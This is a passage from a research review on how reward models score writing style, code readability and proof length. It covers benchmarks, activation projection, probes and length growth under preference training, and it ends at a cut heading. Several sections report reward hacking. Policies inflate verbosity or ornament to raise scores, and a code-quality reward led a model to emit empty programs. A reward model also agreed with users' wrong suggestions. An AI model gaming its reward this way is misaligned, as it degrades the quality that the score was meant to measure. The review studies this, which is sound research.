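Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so much of the difference comes from a minority of very long preferred responses. The paper doesn't report how a rule that always picks the longer response would score, so we can't tell how much of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's 81.8% required any judgement of style. The scalar models' poor results suggest that they weren't simply rewarding length, since they would then probably have scored above chance.

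The annotators' scale also favours flair over simplicity. The top mark, a 3, requires originality and often some surprise, and the guidelines give "a competent product manual" as an example of a 2. A brief, clear manual might therefore miss the top mark however well it does its job. But the guidelines also penalise overly ornate sentences, grand but vague statements, needlessly technical words and templates that put a subheading above every paragraph.

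The paper lists "linguistic elegance" as part of stylistic sophistication, one of the three dimensions its scores were meant to capture. But each annotator gave a response one overall score, which combined elegance with originality, emotional force and everything else. So a model could agree with these scores four times in five and still judge elegance poorly.

Models do better when the criteria are explicit. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested how well models recognise whether writing meets specific requirements. On its correlation measure, human annotators scored 95.7, a 72-billion-parameter LLM judge 93.6, and two Skywork-V2 scalar reward models 75.4 and 82.5. An LLM judge can apply a stated standard almost as well as people do, so its poor results on WritingPreferenceBench seem to reflect a difference in taste more than an inability to read closely.

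### Five tests of writing quality

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five datasets into a Writing Quality Benchmark of 4,729 comparisons. It also introduces reward models, called WQRM, trained on corrections by professional writers. The table compares the accuracy of the best WQRM with that of a Skywork scalar reward model, GPT-4o as an LLM judge, and Pangram, a commercial tool that detects AI-written text but does not assess quality.

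| Dataset | What it compares | Skywork 8B | GPT-4o | Pangram | WQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Acclaimed authors and AI imitations | 90.3% | 7.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 68.1% | 56.2% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and their edited versions | 54.2% | 37.8% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Acclaimed authors and human imitators | 34.0% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
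| LM Arena | AI responses, by visitors' votes | 55.8% | 55.4% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Average | | 60.5% | 40.9% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues write that most existing models barely beat chance. That is true on average, but some models have strong and opposite preferences. GPT-4o chose the AI imitation over the acclaimed author's writing more than nine times in ten, while the Skywork model nearly always chose the author's.

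The first dataset is also a doubtful test of quality, because Pangram gets a perfect score by detecting which passage a machine wrote. Without that dataset, WQRM still has the highest average, at 67.9%, followed by Pangram at 56.2%. The Skywork model falls almost to chance, at 53.0%, and GPT-4o averages 49.3%.

Nobody judged the pairs in two of the datasets, Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic. The researchers assumed that the acclaimed author's passage was better. That is reasonable when the other passage is by GPT-4o, but the imitators in Style Mimic were trained writers, and an expert might prefer some of their versions. The Skywork model chose the imitation in two thirds of the Style Mimic pairs, so its true error rate may be lower than that. It clearly tends to favor the imitations, though, since random choices would almost never produce such an uneven split over 150 pairs.

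One of those pairs suggests what the preference might be. In a passage by Cheryl Strayed about her mother's last day, the narrator keeps returning to the blue of her mother's eyes in short, broken sentences. The imitation also describes the eyes but explains what they expressed, including "a commitment to her own dignity". If other imitators also explained more than the originals did, a reward model that favours explicit statements would tend to choose their versions, though the paper doesn't test this.

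WQRM predicted the votes of LM Arena's visitors no better than chance. Since it was trained on the preferences of professional editors, this fits the earlier finding that trained and untrained readers often prefer different prose. But o3, the most accurate of the other systems, reached only 59.6%, so these votes may be hard to predict from writing quality, whoever judges it.

### What the editors removed

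WQRM was trained on LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. Each paragraph has about eight edits and a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The best WQRM learned both to predict these scores and to pick the edited version over the draft. Although fairly small, it did better than versions built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The editors targeted clichés, purple prose, badly constructed sentences and exposition that told readers what they already understood. In one draft, a narrator waits in a car during a storm and the rain drums in time with his heartbeat. The editor kept the rain but cut the comparison. After this and similar edits, the paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0. In another draft, a grieving mother's recovery is "a delicate bloom unfurling in the wake of a harsh winter". In the edited version, she slowly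 emerges from her grief.

These corrections come closer to teaching elegance than ordinary preference pairs do. The draft and the revision tell the same story, so the difference between them largely reflects which words a professional thought unnecessary. The editors also flagged passages that lacked specific detail, so the lesson is not just to write less.

A reward model could still do well on the pairs by learning a cruder rule, such as penalizing length if the edited version is usually shorter. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested WQRM's sensitivity by applying the edits to a draft one at a time, and found that each edit raised the median score by 0.2. This shows that WQRM responds to small changes, but a model that only counted words or stock phrases could produce the same rise. A stricter test would compare good and bad edits that remove the same number of words.

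LAMP also contains no paragraphs written by people from scratch, so the researchers doubted that WQRM could recognise excellent human prose. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, all scored 7.5. They based these scores on the writers' standing, and nobody rated the individual paragraphs. The retrained model's median score was 8.9 for passages by 50 award-winning authors, and its medians were between 4.8 and 6.6 for passages that language models wrote from brief prompts. Most of the 50 authors were not in its training data, so it had learned something general about literary prose, which could be quality or the signs of human authorship that Pangram detects.

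Other researchers now use WQRM to measure writing quality. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used it to test whether less predictable prose is better. Passages with more uncertainty scored slightly higher, but the correlation was only about 0.11 for model-written text, so WQRM mainly rewards something other than unpredictability.

### Whether professional writers agree with the score

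Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked nine professional writers to judge text that WQRM had scored. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Models trained on the LAMP edits then produced 20 revisions of each draft. Three writers ranked the first draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision, with overall quality as the only stated criterion.

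Experts ranked the highest-scoring revision best, at 1.58 on average, followed by the random revision at 2.09 and the first draft at 2.26. WQRM and the experts preferred the same text in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. When the gap was half a point or less, an individual expert was 55% likely to prefer the higher-scoring text, compared with 80% when it was above three points. A developer could therefore trust WQRM to choose between a poor paragraph and a good one, but not between two with nearly equal scores.

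The study's design may have raised the agreement between WQRM and the experts somewhat. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below its first draft, so an expert who simply preferred revisions to drafts would match WQRM's ranking in two of the three comparisons in every set. The comparison between the two revisions is more informative, and there the experts still ranked the higher-scoring one clearly better on average.

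The 66% result is better than it sounds, because experts disagree with one another and no score could agree with all of them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of how much experts agree, including kappa, the statistic that Chakrabarty and Dhillon used for their literary judges. When experts decided whether short stories passed or failed on particular criteria, kappa was 0.27 for coherence, 0.39 for structure, 0.44 for voice and 0.66 for theme. Seven joke writers who rated how funny 80 texts were reached 0.40 on a similar statistic.

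### Readability as a separate score for code

Tests can show whether a program works, so correctness is easier to separate from style in code than in prose. *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) was an early attempt to define qualities other than correctness. LLM judges rated code on five of them, including readability, coding style, and "complexity and efficiency".

These labels don't correspond exactly to simplicity. "Complexity and efficiency" refers to speed and use of resources, so a program could score well by using an intricate, fast method instead of an obvious one. Readability covers clear structure, but also meaningful documentation and comments, which make code longer. Plainness and brevity can therefore conflict, as they did in the four answers about odd numbers.

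Paul and colleagues measured readability with a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of code samples in eight programming languages. About 1,500 of the pairs test readability and maintainability, and most of these come from changes to public software projects. In each of these changes, a programmer rewrote a file to improve its style, the project accepted the change, and several language models confirmed that this was its only purpose. The rewritten version counts as the better one.

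| Reward model | Correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B | 88.8% | 65.8% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | 87.3% | 75.1% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 87.6% |

Every model in the table judged correctness better than readability. On readability, two general-purpose models picked the accepted version three times in four, while AceCodeRM-32B, which specializes in code, did worse than chance. Paul and colleagues describe existing models as having limited proficiency beyond correctness, which is too harsh for readability given the first two models' results.

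The researchers' own Themis models did best, partly because they were trained on the same kind of accepted change, taken from other projects and earlier years. Training the 8-billion-parameter version only on correctness taught it little about readability. It scored 90.3% on correctness but 62.3% on readability. Training only on readability raised the readability score to 71.1%, and training on all five criteria raised it to 86.1%, so learning some criteria helped the model judge others.

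The model also scored higher on readability when its instructions named only that criterion (86.1%) than when they listed all five (82.5%). Naming a single criterion seems to ease the problem of combining every quality into one number.

Generative reward models did badly here, the reverse of the result on WritingPreferenceBench. One 8-billion-parameter model, R3, reached 52.9% on correctness and 27.2% on readability. Paul and colleagues attribute this partly to coarse scores. A model that writes a score for each program will often give both the same score, and if ties count as failures, accuracy can fall far below 50%. The poor results may therefore come from the scoring method as much as from the models' judgement. Neither study settles whether written reasoning helps a model assess style.

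### How close these labels come to programmers' judgement

An accepted change is better evidence of programmers' taste than an LLM judge's rating, because someone responsible for the code agreed to keep it. But the maintainer may have accepted it to satisfy a project rule on naming or indentation, without finding the new version much easier to read. The dataset doesn't record the maintainer's reason, and no programmer compared the two versions blind.

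Ratings suitable for such a comparison already exist. *Back to the Future* (2026) collects 1,100 code samples that people had rated for readability or related qualities, and uses them to test software that predicts the ratings. It also makes code deliberately harder to read and checks whether the predicted ratings fall, much as researchers do with counterfactual pairs of prose. The software isn't a reward model, but researchers could test reward models in the same two ways.

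In *FunPRM* (2026), three graduate-level computer scientists compared pairs of correct programs for 100 problems and consistently found the more modular ones easier to read. The modular programs came from a system that prompts a language model to divide its code into functions and scores each function as a step. The prompt made the code modular, so the comparison supports writing code that way but doesn't show whether the scores track readability.

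Developers can't assume that correct code will also be readable. *PreMaQ* (2026) compared four language models and found that the larger ones wrote correct code more often, but their code was not necessarily easier to maintain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, found no well-documented studies that trained a model against a learned readability score and then measured the result with independent instruments.

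### Shortening proofs by counting symbols

Developers can also measure simplicity directly instead of asking raters to judge it. This works well for formal proofs, which the program Lean can check. Language models trained only to produce valid proofs often write very long ones. The system Seed-Prover solved a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with 4,357 lines of Lean, about 16 times as long as the same proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

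Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model to shorten such proofs. They defined length as the number of Lean tokens, which are roughly the names and symbols in the proof. Comments and line breaks don't count, and a long name costs no more than a short one, so the model gains nothing by making names cryptic. If x is the original proof and y the new one, the reward is

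reward = (length of x − length of y) / length of x

when y is valid and no longer than x, and zero otherwise. (The printed formula has the two lengths the wrong way round, but the text makes the intention clear.) Cutting a proof from 1,000 tokens to 400 earns 0.6. A 100-token proof with a gap in its logic earns nothing.

In one version of the method, the model generates 64 shorter proofs, Lean discards the invalid ones, and the shortest valid proof becomes the starting point for the next round. After eight rounds, the last two with 1,024 proposals each, proofs were on average 87.9% shorter in one standard collection of competition problems and 57.2% shorter in a harder collection. Four Seed-Prover proofs from the Olympiad shrank by 44% to 54%.

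Such a blunt measure is usable because Lean checks the proof. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a system in which rewarding code quality alone led the model to produce empty programs or bare comments, since a program that does nothing has no faults of style. A proof can't earn a reward that way because it still has to prove the theorem. No comparable automatic check can verify that a shortened essay still includes everything it should, so a reward for brevity would also reward leaving things out.

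The shortest valid proof isn't always the most elegant. Most of the shortened proofs ran faster, but a few became much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brief command to try every case. A mathematician would probably call that crude. When Gu and colleagues minimised computing effort instead of length, these slow proofs disappeared and the results were only slightly longer. The fault was easy to find and correct because the measure was explicit. A similar fault in a learned score can be harder to find because the score is based on thousands of human choices.

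Gu and colleagues argue that long proofs are hard for people to understand, but they don't report asking anyone whether the shorter ones are easier. This is worth checking because mathematicians barely associated "minimal" with "beautiful" in their own ratings. These studies of code and proofs measure accepted changes, readability, maintainability, length or computing effort, but none isolates elegance. To isolate it, researchers could show mathematicians several valid proofs of the same theorem, matched for length, ask which is the most elegant, and compare the answers with a reward model's scores.

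## Evidence from inside reward models

Counterfactual pairs and expert labels test a reward model from the outside, by comparing the scores of different texts. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. They can use these to check whether the model represents a feature such as verbosity, and developers can sometimes remove the feature's effect on the score without retraining.

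### Finding a direction and projecting it out

By the end of an answer, a reward model has condensed the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers, typically several thousand. The final layer usually multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the score. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, like a position on a map but with more dimensions, so rewriting an answer moves its point in some direction.

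Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, find the direction for verbosity by averaging the activations of many verbose answers, doing the same for concise versions, and subtracting the second average from the first. They scale the difference to a length of 1 and call it p. They then remove it from the activation h of any answer:

new h = h − α (p · h) p

The dot product p · h multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the products, which measures how far h extends along p. Setting α to 1, as they did for length, removes that part completely, an operation called projection.

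Suppose a reward model has only two activations, which average (1, 2) for concise answers and (4, 6) for verbose ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p = (0.6, 0.8). Let the final layer's weights be 0.2 and 0.1.

| Version | Activation | Score | Activation after projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | (1, 2) | 0.4 | (−0.32, 0.24) | −0.04 |
| Verbose | (4, 6) | 1.4 | (−0.32, 0.24) | −0.04 |

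Before projection, the verbose version scores 1 point higher, which gives it a predicted win rate of 73%. After projection, the two versions score the same. Real pairs don't all differ in exactly the same direction, so projection usually shrinks the gap without eliminating it.

In this example, each unit of movement along p adds 0.2 to the score. If it subtracted 0.2 instead, the model would penalise verbosity, and the same projection would remove the penalty. A developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the bias raises or lowers the score.

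Projection can also remove useful information. Suppose that correcting an error moves the activation by (5, 0), which raises the score by 1 point. Part of that movement lies along p, so after projection the correction raises the score by only 0.4.

### Length bias in both directions

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the oldest, from 2023, is built on a small network called DeBERTa. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write 100 solutions to each of many grade-school math problems, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. Llama then rewrote the correct one to be at least two to three times longer. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

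Each reward model compared the incorrect answer with each of the two correct versions. A model unaffected by length would pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Concise correct, after projection | Verbose correct, before | Verbose correct, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
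| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length. It picked the verbose correct answers mostly because they were long, and projection returned its accuracy to roughly chance. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Projection closed most of that gap for three of them, but the change for the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, was too small to rule out chance.

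Preferring the shorter of two correct answers would be reasonable, and people chose the shorter version in about two thirds of the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. But the AllenAI model's penalty for verbosity sometimes outweighed correctness. The model scored the incorrect answer above the concise correct one in 18.8% of pairs, and above the verbose correct one in 43.8%.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained with and without the curation. The verbose rewrites may also differ from the original solutions in more than length. The researchers checked the originals but don't mention checking the rewrites, and the fairly weak language model that wrote them could have introduced mistakes or muddle. If it did, the direction the researchers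 removed would include those faults as well as verbosity.

In the "rather than" experiment by Zamaraeva and colleagues, the same three Skywork models usually scored a sentence higher with an extra clause than without it. So these models don't simply reward or penalise length. An extra clause may add information, whereas tripling the length of a finished solution mostly adds padding.

### What the length repair changes in practice

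A developer who uses best-of-N chooses among answers that a language model wrote without being told to pad them, and few are as long-winded as the verbose rewrites. Fein and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with 64 candidate answers to each of 807 mathematics problems. For the four newer reward models, the correlation between length and score within each set of candidates was between −0.02 and 0.03 even before projection. Projection changed the accuracy of the answers these models chose by at most 0.2 percentage points. It helped only the DeBERTa model, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The reversed bias therefore appears in extreme cases but made little difference to this ordinary selection task.

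For general instructions, the researchers built a new direction from the longest and shortest candidate answers to each prompt. They then compared the answers chosen before and after projection, using a win rate adjusted for length. The answers chosen after projection won slightly more than half the time for four models, but only 46.2% of the time for the AllenAI model, which had penalised verbose solutions most severely.

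The same experiment shows why a correlation over a whole dataset can mislead. Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation among those answers matters more. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues adjusts scores for the overall relationship between length and reward. It lowered the average strength of the correlation across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. Projection lowered the same-prompt average to 0.035.

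Projection reduces general accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test for reward models, the average fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Projection also leaves the network's weights unchanged, and a developer can switch it off, whereas the repair that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, adding training pairs, changes the weights.

Projection reduced the penalty for hedging more consistently. When the researchers began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6 percentage points on average. After projection, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The original penalty suggests a strong preference for direct wording, but an unhedged answer is also shorter and more confident, so the result doesn't isolate a preference for plainness.

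### Why model style is harder to remove

To test whether reward models favour the style of particular language models, as Verhoeven and colleagues found with PRISM, Fein and colleagues calculated how predictable an answer was to one language model compared with nine others:

relative predictability = s(this model) − median of s(the other nine)

Here s is the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. If s is −0.50 for a Qwen model and the median for the other models is −0.60, the answer scores +0.10 and counts as unusually Qwen-like. The researchers correlated this score with the rewards for 4,800 answers from 24 language models.

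The table shows five of the ten language models. A positive number means that answers resembling that model's writing tended to receive higher rewards.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
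| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

Across the ten language models, the average strength of the correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12. The largest correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward rankings.

Fein and colleagues interpret these correlations as a sign that reward models reward familiar styles. But every reward model gave higher scores to text that suited the larger Qwen2.5 model, and none did so for text that suited the smaller one. A more capable language model may be better at predicting good answers, so part of the correlation may reflect quality. The researchers tried several variants of the measure and several sets of language models, but they didn't hold the content of the answers fixed.

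They argue that projection can't remove this sensitivity because style is mixed up with content and depends on the prompt, but they don't report rewards before and after projecting out a style direction. As evidence, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish two groups of answers by their activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the classifiers separated the groups.

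| Feature | AUC of first classifier | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Model style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

The first classifier detected style less accurately than length. But after one direction was removed, the second classifier did little better than chance on style for four of the five reward models, which is only weak evidence that style is spread over many directions. A better reason to expect projection to fail is that a single direction captured style poorly to begin with, so removing it could leave much of the models' sensitivity to style.

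The researchers did test projection on a reward model's tendency to agree with users. On a set of general-knowledge questions, projection reduced the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But when the model would otherwise have been wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. Projecting out a style could do similar damage if good content tends to be written in that style.

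Elegance would pose the same problem, since the difference between the average activations of elegant and plodding proofs would also reflect their different arguments.

### Whether complexity and verbosity can be read from activations

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model scores a short, correct answer 1.23 and a long, wrong one −0.92. The scores alone can't show whether the model responded to correctness, brevity or both.

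Huo and colleagues trained probes to see what information the activations contain. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of an answer from a reward model's final activations, while the reward model stays unchanged. They used human ratings of complexity and verbosity from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Complexity ranged from language a child could follow to expert vocabulary, so it is roughly the opposite of plainness.

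In the easy version of the test, the probe only had to distinguish basic answers from expert ones, or succinct answers from verbose ones. Many reward models scored around 91% on complexity and 82% on verbosity. High scores were easier to reach because about 87% of the training answers were basic and 75% were succinct. Five reward models had identical scores of 90.9% and 82.2%, and no model exceeded 82.2% on verbosity. Most likely, those probes gave every answer the more common label.

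The hard version has three levels for each property and is more informative. On complexity, four reward models shared a score of 38.2%, probably by always giving the same label, while most of those built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models scored between 57% and 62%. Their activations therefore do contain information about plainness. But the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chat model reached 56.1%, so most of this information was probably present before reward training. (One sentence in the paper describes such baselines as trained reward models, but its tables say they were not trained on preference data.)

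The evidence on verbosity is weaker. Three models scored exactly 62.1%, again probably by repeating one label, and the best reached 70.1%. Fein and colleagues could separate long solutions from short ones almost perfectly in the newer models, but the HelpSteer raters judged length relative to what the prompt required. Detecting that an answer is longer than it needs to be is harder than detecting that it is long, and closer to recognising elegance.

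### Why readable information may not affect the score

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that a reward model uses a property in its score. In the example with weights of 0.2 and 0.1, suppose that replacing jargon with plain words moves the activation by (1, −2). The first change adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.2, so the score stays the same even though a probe could identify every plain answer.

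The results for length show that how well a classifier can detect a property doesn't always match how much that property influences the reward model. The first classifier separated verbose from concise solutions with an AUC of 0.999 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.837 for DeBERTa, yet verbosity changed Skywork's accuracy by only 7.5 percentage points and DeBERTa's by 34.2. Researchers have to change a property, in the text or in the activations, to find out whether it affects the score.

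Huo and colleagues propose a different way to tell which properties a score relies on. They group the activations of rated answers into clusters for each property and measure a new answer's distance from the centre of each cluster. They interpret a shorter distance to mean that the score relies more on that property. But the distance doesn't depend on the final layer's weights, so it can be short even when the property has no effect on the score. The distance may be more useful for flagging unusual answers whose scores deserve less trust.

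They also report that reward models with more accurate probes produced better policies, with correlations above 0.8 for every property. The ten reward models compared were trained on 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More training data could have improved both the probes and the policies, so the correlation doesn't show that the information in the activations made the policies better.

### Searching without naming a feature first

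Probes and projections require a researcher to name a feature and provide labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder could find features nobody had thought of. Movva and colleagues used one to find differences between answers in preference data. Applying the method to a reward model's own activations might reveal a feature for padding or for a stock phrase.

A researcher would still have to remove such a feature to learn whether it affects the score. According to Fein and colleagues, Casademunt and colleagues have removed directions found by sparse autoencoders while training language models, but they did so to prevent misaligned behaviour, not to change which responses a reward model scores highly. Fein and colleagues instead used the difference between averages because it had been the best method for detecting concepts on the AxBench benchmark.

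Researchers can also use a reward model to score every possible answer if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that the model treats as one unit. Models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma had about 256,000.

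In a small Gemma-based model, capitalization affected the score. "LOVE" received 4.56, "love" up to 4.34 and "Love" 4.28. The gap between "LOVE" and "Love" corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 57% for "LOVE", although the capitals add no meaning. But "WONDER" scored lower than "wonder", so capitals did not raise scores in general.

Christian and colleagues also report that reward models overvalue common tokens, though with exceptions. The same small model ranked the rare word "felicity" above both "JOY" and "bliss", so the bias is not a consistent preference for plain words. The method also can't test brevity or elegance, because a one-token answer has no sentence structure and nothing to cut.

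### Tastes inherited from the base model

A reward model may keep some biases of the language model it was built from, even after training on human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

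Across ten reward models, those built on Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the base models gave to these words. They then trained new reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, and reported that the difference was repeatable and "surprisingly durable". Since these new models learned from the same raters' choices, those choices can't explain the difference between them.

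These results concern values, but one of the comparisons also revealed a difference in style. To find the words on which two language models differ most, Christian and colleagues calculated

difference = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives to a token and q is the probability that Llama gives to it. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would use from dominating the results. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the token that most favoured Gemma was the double asterisk that marks bold type, at −0.506, ahead of "Love" at −0.386. A value of −0.506 would arise, for example, if Gemma began its answer in bold 40% of the time and Llama 4%.

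A reward model built on Gemma might therefore start with a preference for bold type that didn't come from its raters. The comparison doesn't test this, because it measured what the language models tend to write, not how reward models score formatting. Both language models had also already been trained further as chat models, so Gemma's tendency to use bold may itself come from earlier preference data.

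The figures from Fein and colleagues allow a rough check on other aspects of style. If reward models inherited a preference for their base model's writing, Skywork-Qwen-8B should favour text that suits Qwen3 8B, the model it was built on. The correlation was only 0.06, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. But Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average, so there may still be a small effect.

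Training seems to affect how reward models handle verbosity more than the base model does. Skywork-Llama-8B lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy when the correct solution was verbose, and Skywork-Qwen-8B, which has a different base but the same training procedure, lost 13.9. The AllenAI model, which has the same Llama base as Skywork-Llama-8B but different training, lost 25.0. With only three models, this is suggestive at best. A firmer test would be to train several bases on the same preference pairs and compare how each model scores concise and padded versions of the same answers.

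## What models write after being trained on these scores

A reward model affects readers only through the answers it selects and the language models trained on its scores. Some researchers have trained the same language model on different rewards and compared the results, which can show how the reward changed the model's writing. Others have counted how often certain writing habits appear in released models, whose training is mostly private. These counts may fit an explanation based on reward models, but they can't confirm it.

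### How a slight bonus becomes a habit

The sixteen answers in the earlier best-of-N example had equal content, so any bonus for lists decided the outcome. Answers usually differ in quality too, and those differences can outweigh a small bonus. Suppose half of a language model's answers are ornate, half are plain, and the two kinds are equally good on average. Within each kind, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds 0.5 for ornament. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a bonus of that size means raters would prefer an ornate answer to an equally good plain one 62% of the time.

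If a developer draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be ornate 71% of the time, or about 77% of the time with 64 answers. The bonus for ornate answers matters more here than in a single comparison because the winner comes from the top of the range. Ornate and plain answers are equally common among those that score around 0.25, but ornate answers outnumber plain ones by 2.4 to 1 among those that score around 2.

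The effect compounds if the developer trains the language model on the winners and repeats the process. A model that starts the second round with 71% ornate answers will produce winners that are ornate 86% of the time, and a third round raises this to 94%. (This assumes that the model copies the winners' mix of styles and that the spread in quality stays the same.)

In this example, the ornament doesn't harm the content. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score without raising the quality that the score was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that surface features such as verbosity are the most common target, partly because a policy can add them more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

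### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a developer optimises a policy too far against a reward model. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, because asking people to judge every stage of training would have been expensive. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold-standard model. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation lowered the gold-standard score, which they called overoptimisation.

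The gap between the proxy and gold-standard scores grew with both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point for the same gain, but the relationship between the two scores was similar for both methods. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, and the gap grew by about as much as it did for smaller ones, so using a more capable policy did not protect against a flawed reward model.

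The gold-standard model is also a reward model, so the experiment would not reveal any preference it shared with the proxies. If both gave longer answers higher scores, added length would have looked like an improvement. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a developer can usefully compare up to roughly 64 to 256 candidates, after which the reward model's errors outweigh the benefit of having more to choose from.

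### Length growth in early preference training

Length was the best-known early example of a preference that training magnified. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the apparent gain from RLHF at the time came from longer answers, and linked this to a preference for length in the training data.

However, the human preference for longer answers could be very small. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of human choices. Preferred answers were about 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and about 8% longer in a collection of Reddit summaries. After training on these choices, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers that were on average twice as long. Smaller values of β, which weaken the penalty for departing from the starting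 model, produced longer answers.

Park and colleagues used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their result shows that training on preferences can exaggerate a difference in length, but not that an ordinary reward model would exaggerate it to the same degree. They also tested a repair that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token:

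adjusted reward = reward − α × length

With this adjustment, models trained with a small β gave answers about as short as those from models trained with a large β. GPT-4 preferred the adjusted models' answers more often, by close to 20% for dialogue and 15% for summaries. Since average lengths were similar, GPT-4's bias toward long answers can't easily explain the difference. The models had evidently learned something useful from the preferences besides length.

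LLM judges complicate research from this period because they can share the bias that researchers are trying to measure. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of language models in which GPT-4's verdicts correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in an answer. Longer answers may also have been better, but a developer who relied on those verdicts could easily mistake added length for improvement.

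Not all newer reward models favour longer answers. The four that Fein and colleagues tested penalised padded solutions. But a recent experiment shows that training on a general reward model can still produce very long answers.

### One language model trained on four rewards

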